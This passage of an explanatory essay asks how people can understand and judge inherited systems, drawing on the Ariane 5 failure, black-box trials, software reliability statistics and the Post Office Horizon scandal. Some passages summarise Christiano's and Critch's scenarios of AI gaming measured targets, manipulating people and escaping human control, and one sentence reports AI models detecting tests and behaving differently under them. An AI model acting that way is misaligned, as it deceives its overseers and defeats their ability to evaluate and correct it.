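"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" draws only cautious conclusions about neuroscience, since a brain is not a processor. Its test of neuroscience methods was also hard. The researchers watched only the start-up of three games, and simple programs written for the test, each repeating a single operation, would probably have taught them more. They also thought that someone who already understood binary arithmetic might have looked for the circuit that adds and found it. The researchers who interpreted the Antikythera mechanism had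 this kind of advantage, since they knew astronomy before they counted the gear teeth.

Even a complete explanation of how the chip works would leave out what people used it for. The circuit that adds two numbers works the same way for a high score as for a household budget. Someone who inherited the chip and wanted to know why a gorilla appeared on the screen would have to look at the game, and then at the people who enjoyed playing it.

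### The same behaviour, several goals

Even an heir who overcame all these difficulties and knew exactly what a system would do in every situation could not infer its goal from its behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were interested in computers that learn what people want by watching them, but the result applies to anything that may pursue its goals badly.

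They split an agent into two parts. One is a goal, written *R*, which assigns a score to every action in every situation. The other is a planner, written *p*, which turns a goal into behaviour and includes all the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. The agent's behaviour, π, is what the planner produces from the goal:

π = *p*(*R*).

The observer knows the system's behaviour, π, and wants to find its goal, *R*. But for any behaviour and any goal, there is some planner, or way of turning goals into behaviour, that connects them. A planner that produces π whatever the goal is enough to prove this. For example, a chess player who loses every game may be a bad player who wants to win or a brilliant one who wants to lose, and the same record of moves fits both explanations.

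Armstrong and Mindermann found that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a thing. Any explanation of the behaviour has to contain enough information to generate it. An observer with that information needs only a few more lines of code to build explanations that are about as short as possible but that nobody would accept. In one, the agent has no goal and simply behaves that way. In another, its goal is to do exactly what it does, and it succeeds perfectly. In a third, its goal is the opposite, and it always chooses the worst action available.

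A sensible explanation, with a realistic goal and realistic human failings, is probably longer because it has to specify the failings and their strength. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is informal, but they showed that any sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same length, with both the goal and the planner reversed.

The payment records of the benefits office fit at least these descriptions:

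| Supposed goal | How the program pursues it |
|---|---|
| To stop a ring of fraudsters | Well at first, and pointlessly for the last decades |
| To pay the right people on the right day | Badly, for anyone who moves often |
| To save money by wearing claimants down | Fairly well, though it pays everyone who holds out |
| To hold payments for forty-two days after a second move | Perfectly |
| To pay people who move often as fast as possible | Perversely |
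| None | It just runs |

Another thirty years of records would fit all six goals equally well. To choose among them, an heir needs an assumption from outside the records, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. She might assume that civil servants don't usually write programs to spite people who are moving house, and rule out the perverse goal. That seems safe. But if she also assumes that the makers were competent and that their reason still holds, she will rule out the explanation involving fraudsters, which is the correct one. The staff who call the delay a verification step have more or less done this, by assuming that a sensible office would have a sensible reason and then thinking of one.

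An heir can read the program's code as well as observe its behaviour. Reading the code helps, because she can see that the program contains no estimate of fraud risk and no calculation of savings, so it doesn't use either to reach a decision. But this brings her to the fourth row, where the goal is to do what the rule does, and the rows that would help her judge the rule concern people who were never in the program.

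People guess each other's aims correctly all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn by observation. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways, so not everyone shares all of these assumptions. The clerks who work with a programmer share most of his assumptions, but those who inherit the program a century later may share fewer, and they couldn't tell from the program where theirs differed.

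### A function that had outlived its reason

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course about 37 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded. The cause was software that had been useful on an earlier rocket but served no purpose on this one. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes the accident and the software's history.

A rocket has instruments that sense which way it is pointing and how it is moving. Before lift-off, software aligns them by working out which way is down and which way is north. This makes sense only while the rocket stands still. On Ariane 4, the instruments switched to flight mode nine seconds before lift-off, and four seconds later the launcher began operations that would take hours to reset. If controllers halted the countdown between those two points, they would normally have had to wait 45 minutes or more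 for a new alignment and might have missed their chance to launch. So the engineers let the alignment software run for fifty seconds after flight mode began, to give the ground equipment time to take back control. The feature saved a countdown once, in 1989.

Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature. The project kept it for "commonality reasons", and the board presumed that people had thought it unwise to change software that worked well. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than its predecessor. The alignment software, still running for no purpose, used this speed to calculate a number that was too large for the space reserved for it. The error made the unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then mistook a diagnostic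 message for flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

An engineer who examined only the software could have found that it aligned the instruments and stopped after fifty seconds. The engineer could not have learned from the number fifty that the limit had to do with ground equipment or a halted countdown. The code also protected four variables against this kind of error but not three others, and the board found no reason for this in the source code.

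Ariane is not quite a case of a forgotten purpose, however. The requirement was more than ten years old, but the board established the reason for it within five weeks and praised the project's documents. Anyone who asked whether the requirement still applied could have found that reason. A ground test with a simulated Ariane 5 flight would also have exposed the fault, even if the testers did not know what the feature was for.

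The usual advice for people who find something whose purpose they don't know is Chesterton's fence. In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer tells him to go away and think, and says he may be allowed to remove the fence once he can say what it was for. This advice would have helped the young programmer who deleted the benefits rule and broke the cash forecast.

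The people who kept the alignment feature, though, behaved much as Chesterton recommends, and the rocket was lost. When a system's surroundings change, keeping a part without knowing its purpose can be just as dangerous as removing it without knowing, which is what his rule guards against. The board instead put the burden of proof on keeping a function. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists first that the alignment should stop at lift-off and that, in general, no software function should run during flight unless it is needed.

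The two rules conflict only when nobody can find out what the feature is for, as often happens to people who inherit a system. Chesterton's rule, taken strictly, would then forbid them to remove anything, and they would pass on everything that had accumulated, as Weizenbaum feared. It seems reasonable to lean towards keeping a part while the system does the same work in the same conditions, because the part's record is then some evidence for keeping it. That evidence is much weaker when the system moves to a new rocket or a town renumbers its streets, and the part then needs a fresh justification.

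Engineers often settle such doubts by switching the part off for a while, somewhere they can easily switch it on again, and seeing who complains. The benefits office could drop the delay in one district for six months, and would soon learn about the cash forecast. But this method finds only the functions that people need often. If Ariane 4's engineers had switched off the late alignment for a dozen launches, they would very probably have noticed nothing.

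### Rebuilding the source code

Heirs who have only the finished program, and not the source code its programmers wrote, used to be much worse off. Converting source code into a form that a computer can run removes most of what helps a human reader, including the comments and usually the names. Working backwards from the result was slow, skilled work. 404 Media reported that by October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, games suit AI agents so well because a computer can automatically check the rebuilt version against the original.

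Readable code is a large gain because an heir can trace which parts depend on which. The programmer in the benefits office would have seen the link to the cash forecast before she deleted anything. She could also find numbers that might grow too large for their space, as on Ariane. A perfect copy doesn't necessarily bring understanding. The enthusiasts' simulation of Jonas and Kording's chip ran the games without making the circuit any easier to interpret. But an AI that rebuilds a program also breaks it into named pieces and can explain each one, which comes much closer to the engineering student's account.

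However, the names are new. The model could call the benefits rule `fraud_hold`, `verification_delay` or `discourage_frequent_movers`, and the rebuilt program would match the original exactly in each case, because names don't affect what the computer does. The automatic check that makes the method so reliable therefore can't detect a wrong guess about purpose. A reader may trust the name more because everything around it has passed the check.

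Nor would the original source code necessarily have settled the matter. The Ariane investigators had theirs, and it didn't explain the three unprotected variables.

AI could help more by examining records outside the program. A model can read old newspapers, court records and meeting minutes as thoroughly as it reads code. If the office still knew the year the delay first appeared, a model might find a report from the spring of that year about a trial involving a few men, many claims and a row of empty flats.

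## Can a system's effects be judged without knowing how it works?

Even if the office never finds that newspaper report, it can still learn how the six-week delay affects people. Black-box assessment means judging a system only by its inputs, outputs and effects, without looking inside it. The best argument that this can be enough comes from medicine, where doctors have long relied on it when lives are at stake.

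### Medicine without mechanisms

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. Regulators approve a drug if trials show that it helps and doesn't do too much harm, and a convincing account of how it works can't take the place of a trial.

Medicine has good reason to require trials, because plausible explanations have a poor record there. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and much of the tissue around it, on the theory that removing more made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting it to protect them. These people got lung cancer and died more often than those who took none, and the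 researchers stopped the trial early. Researchers have a theory about why each new drug should work, but about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

Some bioethicists defend opaque medical software on the same terms. A program that has learned from thousands of photographs to recognise eye disease can't give a doctor reasons she can follow, but experienced doctors often can't explain their own judgements either. If the program does better in a fair test than one people can understand, a hospital that chooses the understandable one will miss some cases of disease that the other would have caught. These bioethicists would allow such a program only for the task on which it has been tested. They would also compare it with ordinary care in a trial that measures results patients care about, and test it again as medical practice changes.

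How well a system performs depends on how its task is defined. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than simpler methods, but rated patients with asthma as low risk. Hospitals were sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care was keeping them alive. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to admit would have sent home people who badly needed treatment. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

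Defenders of the network reply that it correctly predicted who dies under the usual care. It was wrong only as a prediction of who would die without that care, and a trial of sending low-scoring patients home would have revealed the mistake. That is true, but some people with asthma would have died in the trial, whereas a doctor could have found the same mistake by reading the simpler model.

Critics also point out that an accurate program doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. A doctor may make better use of a less accurate program if she can see what it is doing. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation of how the program reached its answer can make doctor and program more accurate together. These claims are about results, so researchers could settle them with trials that treat understanding as one more thing that might improve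 the outcome.

### What a trial needs

The benefits office could run its own trial even if nobody remembered the fraudsters. For one year, it would randomly choose half of the claimants who had moved twice and pay them on time, while the others waited the usual six weeks.

The office would have to decide beforehand which effects to count. If it counted only the money it paid to people who weren't entitled to it, the delay might seem beneficial, but nobody would have checked who lost their home. The students who built wheels in Lille didn't have to choose a measure because the experimenters had already chosen speed.

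Judging the system's effects would also require a comparison. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 families who wait six weeks for payment lose their homes within the year. That figure alone doesn't show that the delay did harm, since people who move often may be more likely to lose their homes anyway. But if chance alone decided which families waited, and only 40 of the 1,000 families paid on time lost their homes, the delay probably caused the other 20 losses. If the delay had no effect, a gap that large would occur only about four times in a hundred. With 100 families in each group, the same rates would give six lost homes against four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

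The result would hold only for similar people in similar conditions. If rents doubled or the town renumbered its streets, the office would need a new trial. The office would also learn little about fraud, since a gang that gave up decades ago is unlikely to come back during the one year the office is looking.

### Harm that is rare

Suppose the office checks the 1,000 families it paid on time and finds no fraud at all. Fraud might still be fairly common and have escaped the sample by luck. If each claim has a chance *p* of being fraudulent, the chance that one claim is honest is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* separate claims are all honest is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate of fraud that such a clean record leaves believable, statisticians usually look for the *p* at which the record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

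(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The office can therefore say only that fraud probably affects fewer than three claims in 1,000. A drug that killed none of the 3,000 people in a trial might still kill one in 1,000, which would mean a thousand deaths among a million patients, so regulators keep collecting reports of harm after they approve a drug.

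The rule also works for time. A machine that has run for *T* hours without failing probably fails less than 3/*T* times an hour. In civil aviation, the usual requirement for a critical system is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. To show this by observation alone, engineers would have to run the system for three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years, without a failure. A thousand copies running side by side would need 340 years, assuming they meet different situations, because copies of the same program that all receive the same inputs amount to one test.

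The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined a standard that allows a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. One copy of a system that just met this standard would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce the first failure. One failure is too few to estimate a rate with any confidence, so a proper test would take even longer. Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating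 the improvement doesn't avoid the problem. Using data from six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli calculated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Repairs improve reliability less and less because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the testers ran the program almost twelve times as long to get from the 40th failure to the 130th, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

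They also worked out what a clean record is worth to someone who knows nothing else about a program. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

It therefore has a 50 per cent chance of lasting as long again. By the same formula, a program that has run for thirty years without trouble has a 95 per cent chance of lasting another nineteen months, and many people would probably guess much longer. Even this estimate assumes that the program keeps doing the same work in the same surroundings, an assumption that failed on Ariane 5.

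An engineer can be more confident than the test alone justifies only if she already has other grounds for trusting the program, such as knowing that its design is simple or that it differs only slightly from one that has flown for years. Littlewood and Strigini found that these grounds help, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Having two teams write the program separately, so that one version can catch the other's mistakes, also helps less than one would hope, because both teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

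Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is less pessimistic, maintaining that engineers can put a number on software's reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Testing also takes far less time when testers can feed a system inputs faster than it receives them in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day, but can be tested at ten inputs a second, would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million. The benefits program, unlike flight controls, can be tested this way. A computer could run a million invented claims through it in about a day.

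Somebody would then have to decide which of the million answers were right. A second computer could check that the program had followed its own rule, but nobody has a list of what the office should have paid each claimant, and when. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar view in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), when they revisited their argument after nearly twenty years. Cheap computers had made enormous simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the test set-up, and the method for deciding which answers were correct, could be trusted.

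Littlewood and Strigini deny ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can show. But if nobody can demonstrate the required safety in advance, people can decline to use the system, use it with limited confidence, or openly accept a lower standard for its early years. Littlewood and Strigini regard accepting a lower standard as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and object to engineers who make that decision by overstating the evidence.

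### Harm that is slow, and goods that nobody measures

A plane crash is obvious at once, but other harms take decades to appear. From the 1940s, American doctors gave many pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, researchers in Boston linked it to a vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, by then in their teens and twenties. Because this cancer is very rare at that age, a handful of cases in one hospital was enough to make doctors suspicious. If the drug had instead made a common cancer slightly more common, they might never have noticed.

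The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a more general version of this problem in a 2019 essay about how AI might go badly. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that work. It can't do the same to help Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because it gets no result that would show which messages helped. Similarly, a police force can reduce the number of reported crimes by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them.

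Christiano imagined machines that become extremely good at whatever people can measure, while people get no better at judging what they can't measure. Companies would report rising profits, earned more and more by manipulating customers and regulators. Advisers would make investors who wanted to do good with their money feel that they had, whether or not it was true. Many people would vaguely sense that something was wrong, but there might never be a moment when everyone agreed on it. A country that tried to slow down would fall behind the others.

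In the world Christiano describes, a black-box assessment would give excellent results, since the machines would be meeting every target. One objection is that people notice bad measures and replace them. The government has surveyed households in England and Wales about crime since the early 1980s, for example, because victims often don't go to the police. Christiano would presumably answer that a system which learns by trial and error will also learn to produce good survey answers, and will do so faster than people can think of new surveys. That is a forecast, and nobody has measured the speed of either process on the scale he had in mind.

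A trial is impossible if the system is everywhere. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described an economy in which companies hand their management over to AI one after another, because those that do so outcompete the rest. These companies come to trade mostly with each other, too fast and in ways too complicated for people to follow. By the time people are sure that the economy doesn't serve them, they depend on it too much to stop it. In Critch's story, it eventually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and this can happen without any company malfunctioning.

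People could judge this economy without a second one to compare it with, just as they now judge economies without a controlled trial, by looking at other countries or at the past. Several of the harms Critch lists are also easy to measure. For example, anyone can find out that farmland is disappearing without knowing why a company bought it. Opacity therefore causes only part of the damage in this story, by keeping people uncertain for a while. The rest comes from their dependence, as with the operating systems Weizenbaum described. The story also assumes that people continue to see such changes as losses.

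### Systems that behave differently under test

A trial is a guide to ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. An official test follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers, so the software could recognise it from signs such as the car's speed and a steering wheel that stayed still. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

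Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy without seeing any of the software, by putting portable instruments in a few diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The group that funded the work had expected American diesels to be clean. Regulators then questioned the company for more than a year, and it offered technical excuses before admitting in September 2015 what it had done.

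Black-box assessment caught Volkswagen once someone measured the cars in conditions that the software treated as normal driving. The official test had failed because it was the same every time and its rules were public. The road tests showed that the cars polluted but not that anyone intended it, since a fault could have produced similar figures. Computer scientists later found the code that recognised the test, which is stronger evidence of intent.

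This remedy may be harder to apply to AI. Evaluators reported in 2026 that AI models often suspect they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

### When the system keeps the records

Researchers in a drug trial learn of deaths through hospital and registrar records, which are not produced by the drug being tested. British subpostmasters had no such independent source.

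Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run local post offices, often at a counter in their own shop. In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in their branches. Horizon recorded every sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much money the branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less than that, the Post Office expected them to pay the difference.

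Counting the cash at a Post Office branch can't show why it differs from the total in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. If Horizon's total is £10,000 and the branch has £8,000, someone may have stolen £2,000, a clerk may have made a mistake, or Horizon may have recorded money that never arrived. In 2015 Horizon recorded a single £8,000 transfer at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Courts treated Horizon's totals as evidence that money was missing, even though nobody could check them.

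Many subpostmasters covered such shortfalls from their savings, and some altered their accounts to match Horizon's because they could not open for business otherwise. The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, and it used Horizon's figures to accuse subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that it secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, while knowing that Horizon had faults that subpostmasters could not have seen. It did not tell the people it was prosecuting about them. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* puts the total at around 1,000 convictions, including cases brought by other authorities.

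The Post Office could see all the branches, while each subpostmaster could see only one, and many who rang the helpline were left believing that nobody else had the problem. There were more than 700 convictions in fifteen years, almost one a week, among people the Post Office had picked to look after its money. Someone who knew nothing about software could have compared this with the years before Horizon and asked whether so many of them had really begun to steal. But the figures would also have fitted a system that was good at catching thieves, and the Post Office went on insisting that Horizon was robust.

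People outside the Post Office had to put the cases together. Alan Bates, who had lost his own branch in Wales, helped to organise other subpostmasters, and 555 of them sued. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had faults capable of causing the shortfalls. The claimants' accounts had given good grounds for suspicion, but the judgment also relied heavily on Fujitsu's internal records of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. Courts then began to overturn convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the rest.

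In July 2025, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report. The inquiry's summary, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), describes how the Post Office held some people liable for small sums while others went to prison, an ordeal Williams called disastrous. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that at least 59 people had considered suicide, and that Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. He also concluded that senior people at the Post Office should have known the Horizon system was faulty. By the end of September 2026, the authorities had paid about £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for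 postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

Fujitsu's engineers understood Horizon well enough to know about many of its faults, and they kept a list. But the people who had to judge its effects, including juries, didn't have the list, so the system was effectively a black box to them. They judged it by its output, which was also the basis of the accusations.

### The presumption that computers work

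Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer's record in an English criminal court to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended dropping this requirement, as the Post Office had urged in its reply to the Commission. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

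The Commission expected defendants to be able to rebut the presumption easily. According to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*, the Commission thought that very little evidence might be enough from someone who couldn't be expected to produce more, and that nobody would be convicted merely for failing to prove a fault they had no means of proving. The barrister Paul Marshall argues that it wrongly assumed most computer errors are either visible to operators or caused by their own typing. A subpostmaster with a false shortfall saw a normal screen with a wrong number on it, and to prove the number wrong she would usually have needed access to the system that produced it.

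How much the legal presumption that computers are reliable contributed to the subpostmasters' convictions is open to dispute. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption, though it is said to have, in effect, shifted the burden of proof. The government blames the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. In January 2025, in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, it said that no change to the presumption could protect against people who mislead a court.

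Fujitsu staff gave evidence in support of Horizon, and under the old law the Post Office could probably have found someone to state that it worked. But a person making that statement would have had to ask somebody first, and could later have been held responsible for the answer. Under the presumption that the computer was working, a prosecutor could take a case through the courts without anyone in the organisation having asked whether it was.

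The same announcement opened a call for evidence on whether to change the law. The ministry worried that cases would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, since so many cases now depend on digital material. It suggested distinguishing messages that people write, such as texts, from evidence that software generates. The call closed in April 2025.

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69, and a month later she returned with a redrafted version. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a transcript of the House of Lords on 10 March, members of several parties supported a change. The government preferred to work through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run criminal cases, and its plan left the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked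 how a person harmed by a glitch could argue her case without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence.

Some former subpostmasters face an older version of that difficulty. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture that came on floppy disks. Lord Beamish, who had taken up their cases, told the Lords that the Post Office had at first said it had no information about Capture. He and other campaigners had to piece together how it worked from people who came forward. A 2024 report by the consultants Kroll found that Capture, like Horizon, was probably faulty. By March 2026 the first Capture conviction had reached the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal. The woman it had prosecuted had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

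## Can specialists or machines do the understanding for everyone else?

Like the subpostmasters who couldn't look inside Horizon, most people don't understand most of the things they use, and nobody has ever understood all of them. Someone can cross a bridge, take an antibiotic and use a cash machine in one morning without being able to explain how any of them works. That usually causes no trouble, because somebody else can explain them. The pessimist may therefore expect too much of the people who inherit a system. Perhaps they don't have to understand it themselves, as long as specialists or machines do.

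### Relying on someone who knows

Epistemic dependence means relying on what others know because one can't check it oneself. The classic account is the philosopher Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Without having the evidence himself, Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer, and he argued that such beliefs are rational because a layman may have good reasons to think that other people have made the necessary inquiries. Those reasons aren't evidence about lungs, so the case against smoking gets no stronger when one more layman hears that doctors accept it. A chain of people who rely on each other is therefore sound only if it ends with somebody who has the evidence.

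Hardwig thought that anyone who tried to think for himself on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A layman can check an expert by asking other experts, but that only lengthens the chain of people he relies on. He can raise objections, but experts have to judge whether they are any good. Hardwig's one important exception was that a layman may reasonably refuse to defer if he suspects that an expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laymen than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself.

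Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics article from 1983 with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and groups in five regions then searched more than two million pictures to find and measure 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article was obtained. They were all experimenters, so they couldn't have revised the theory that the results might undermine, and neither they nor the theorists could have built the equipment. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence, or the knower in such cases is the whole group.

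If a group can understand something that no single member fully understands, Weizenbaum's complaint that no person or small team understands a large system proves less than he thought. A pension system could be understood as well as that experiment, even if nobody understood all of it. But the physicists met to argue over the draft of their article and could find a colleague to answer almost any question about it, while the benefits office no longer has anyone who can answer such questions about its system.

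The arrangement failed in another way with Horizon. The juries relied on a chain of people that ended, as Hardwig said it should, with people who had the evidence, in this case Fujitsu's engineers. But people along the chain held back what they knew.

### Choosing between experts

When experts disagree, a layperson has to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that could help her while she remains a novice: each expert's arguments, credentials, interests and past record, and the number of other experts who agree with each.

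Arguments give a novice only limited help in choosing between experts, because she can't check the technical steps. She can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman counted this as a modest sign of greater knowledge. He was more doubtful about quick, polished answers, because coaching can make a witness sound well informed.

How much a second opinion adds depends on how the second expert reached it. Write *H* for the claim, and *X* and *Y* for the events that the first and the second expert assert it. Hearing both multiplies the odds on *H* by

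[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)].

Suppose an office wants to move an old program to a new computer and gives the move an even chance of being safe. A consultant who approves 80 per cent of safe moves and 20 per cent of unsafe ones says yes. His approval is four times as likely if the move is safe, so the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If a second consultant, just as good, investigates independently and agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If he only repeats the first one's answer, the chance stays at 80 per cent, because he would have agreed whether or not the move was safe. If he would confirm a correct yes 90 per cent of the time and a mistaken one 45 per cent of the time, his agreement raises the chance to 89 per cent.

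Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that dependent opinions can sometimes add weight and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right, counting opinions can mislead. An office that asks three AI models about its old program may be getting something close to one opinion, because the models have learned from much the same text.

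An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A juror who knew nothing about software could have given Fujitsu's evidence less weight because Fujitsu had supplied the system.

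Goldman thought that an expert's record might be the best evidence of expertise, although a novice seems unable to tell whether the past answers were right. He answered that a question can be technical at one time and easy at another. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. Someone who warns that deleting a rule will break the cash forecast can likewise prove herself right within a month. No later event will let a novice check the claim that the rule has done no harm in thirty years. Records therefore help people find specialists who know how a system works, but are much less useful for finding those who know what it does to people.

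*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more sceptical, and denies that a novice who assesses the experts will reliably reach a better justified judgement. That may be too pessimistic when there are many experts and one of them is an obvious fraud. But most of Goldman's evidence disappears as specialists become scarce. When only one person still knows the program, there is no rival to debate her and nobody to agree with her or vouch for her. Her employer can judge her only by her interests and her record. Specialists may well become scarcer if machines take over the work on which beginners used to learn.

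### How many people need to understand?

Leaving the understanding to specialists seems to require several who can disagree with one another, and outsiders who can challenge them. Yao (2026) makes a similar point about AI in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, writing that the need is "not universal expertise" but for some people who can build systems, others who can interpret them, affected people who can challenge them, and institutions that can revise them.

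Yao argues that even if AI carried out every task flawlessly once somebody had set the goal, people would still have to choose and revise goals, justify relying on the results, contest them, refuse to go on, and keep taking part in the practices where they learn to do these things. Yao uses the term "capacity dissolution" for the loss of these abilities while the results keep coming. Its first signs, such as cleaner essays and fuller hospital records, look like progress. Yao also warns that a community can keep a few experts and still leave most people with no practical way to get reasons or remedies.

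This describes Horizon well. The benefits office has nearly the opposite problem. A claimant could complain and a sympathetic clerk would listen, but neither could find anyone able to give a reason. Yao's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements or estimate of how many people of each kind a society needs.

It also leaves open whether the interpreters have to be human. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) think that at least some must be, even if AI becomes more accurate and less biased than any scientist. They accept relying on a human expert because somebody still has the understanding and can be questioned and held to account. If nobody understands an AI's output, there is no such person. Scientists have always lost skills, such as doing by hand the calculations that software now does, but the understanding has usually passed to specialists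 or toolmakers, and with AI there may be nobody who has it.

Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons to care about the gap in people's understanding. They think understanding is valuable in itself, that people need it to notice and correct failures, and that a society that can't contest the systems it depends on no longer governs itself. The second reason is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the AI is more reliable, because a more reliable AI should also be better at noticing failures. They answer that people need an independent way to confirm that the AI is reliable and pursues their ends. They admit that solving this problem would weaken the second reason, but the third would remain.

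An AI is in some ways easier to question than a human specialist. An agency can ask it about an old program all day, which it can't expect to do with a retired programmer. But as Heidari and Mohseni point out, an AI has no job or reputation to lose if its answers are wrong. The company that made it does have a reputation to lose, but may withdraw the model before anyone discovers the mistake.

Heidari and Mohseni propose a two-part test for delegating research tasks to AI. First, the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the results, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, people who are accountable for their judgements must decide which questions matter and what the answers mean. One objection is that this test could delay a cure. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment that works in trials while others find out why it works, and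 that in an extreme emergency a democratic decision could suspend the first part of the test.

### What a proof checker checks

In mathematics and some kinds of software, people can accept a result without trusting the person or machine that produced it. A proof assistant, such as the program Lean, checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. One reason people wanted this was Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, which combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with long computer calculations. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees spent years on it without being able to certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

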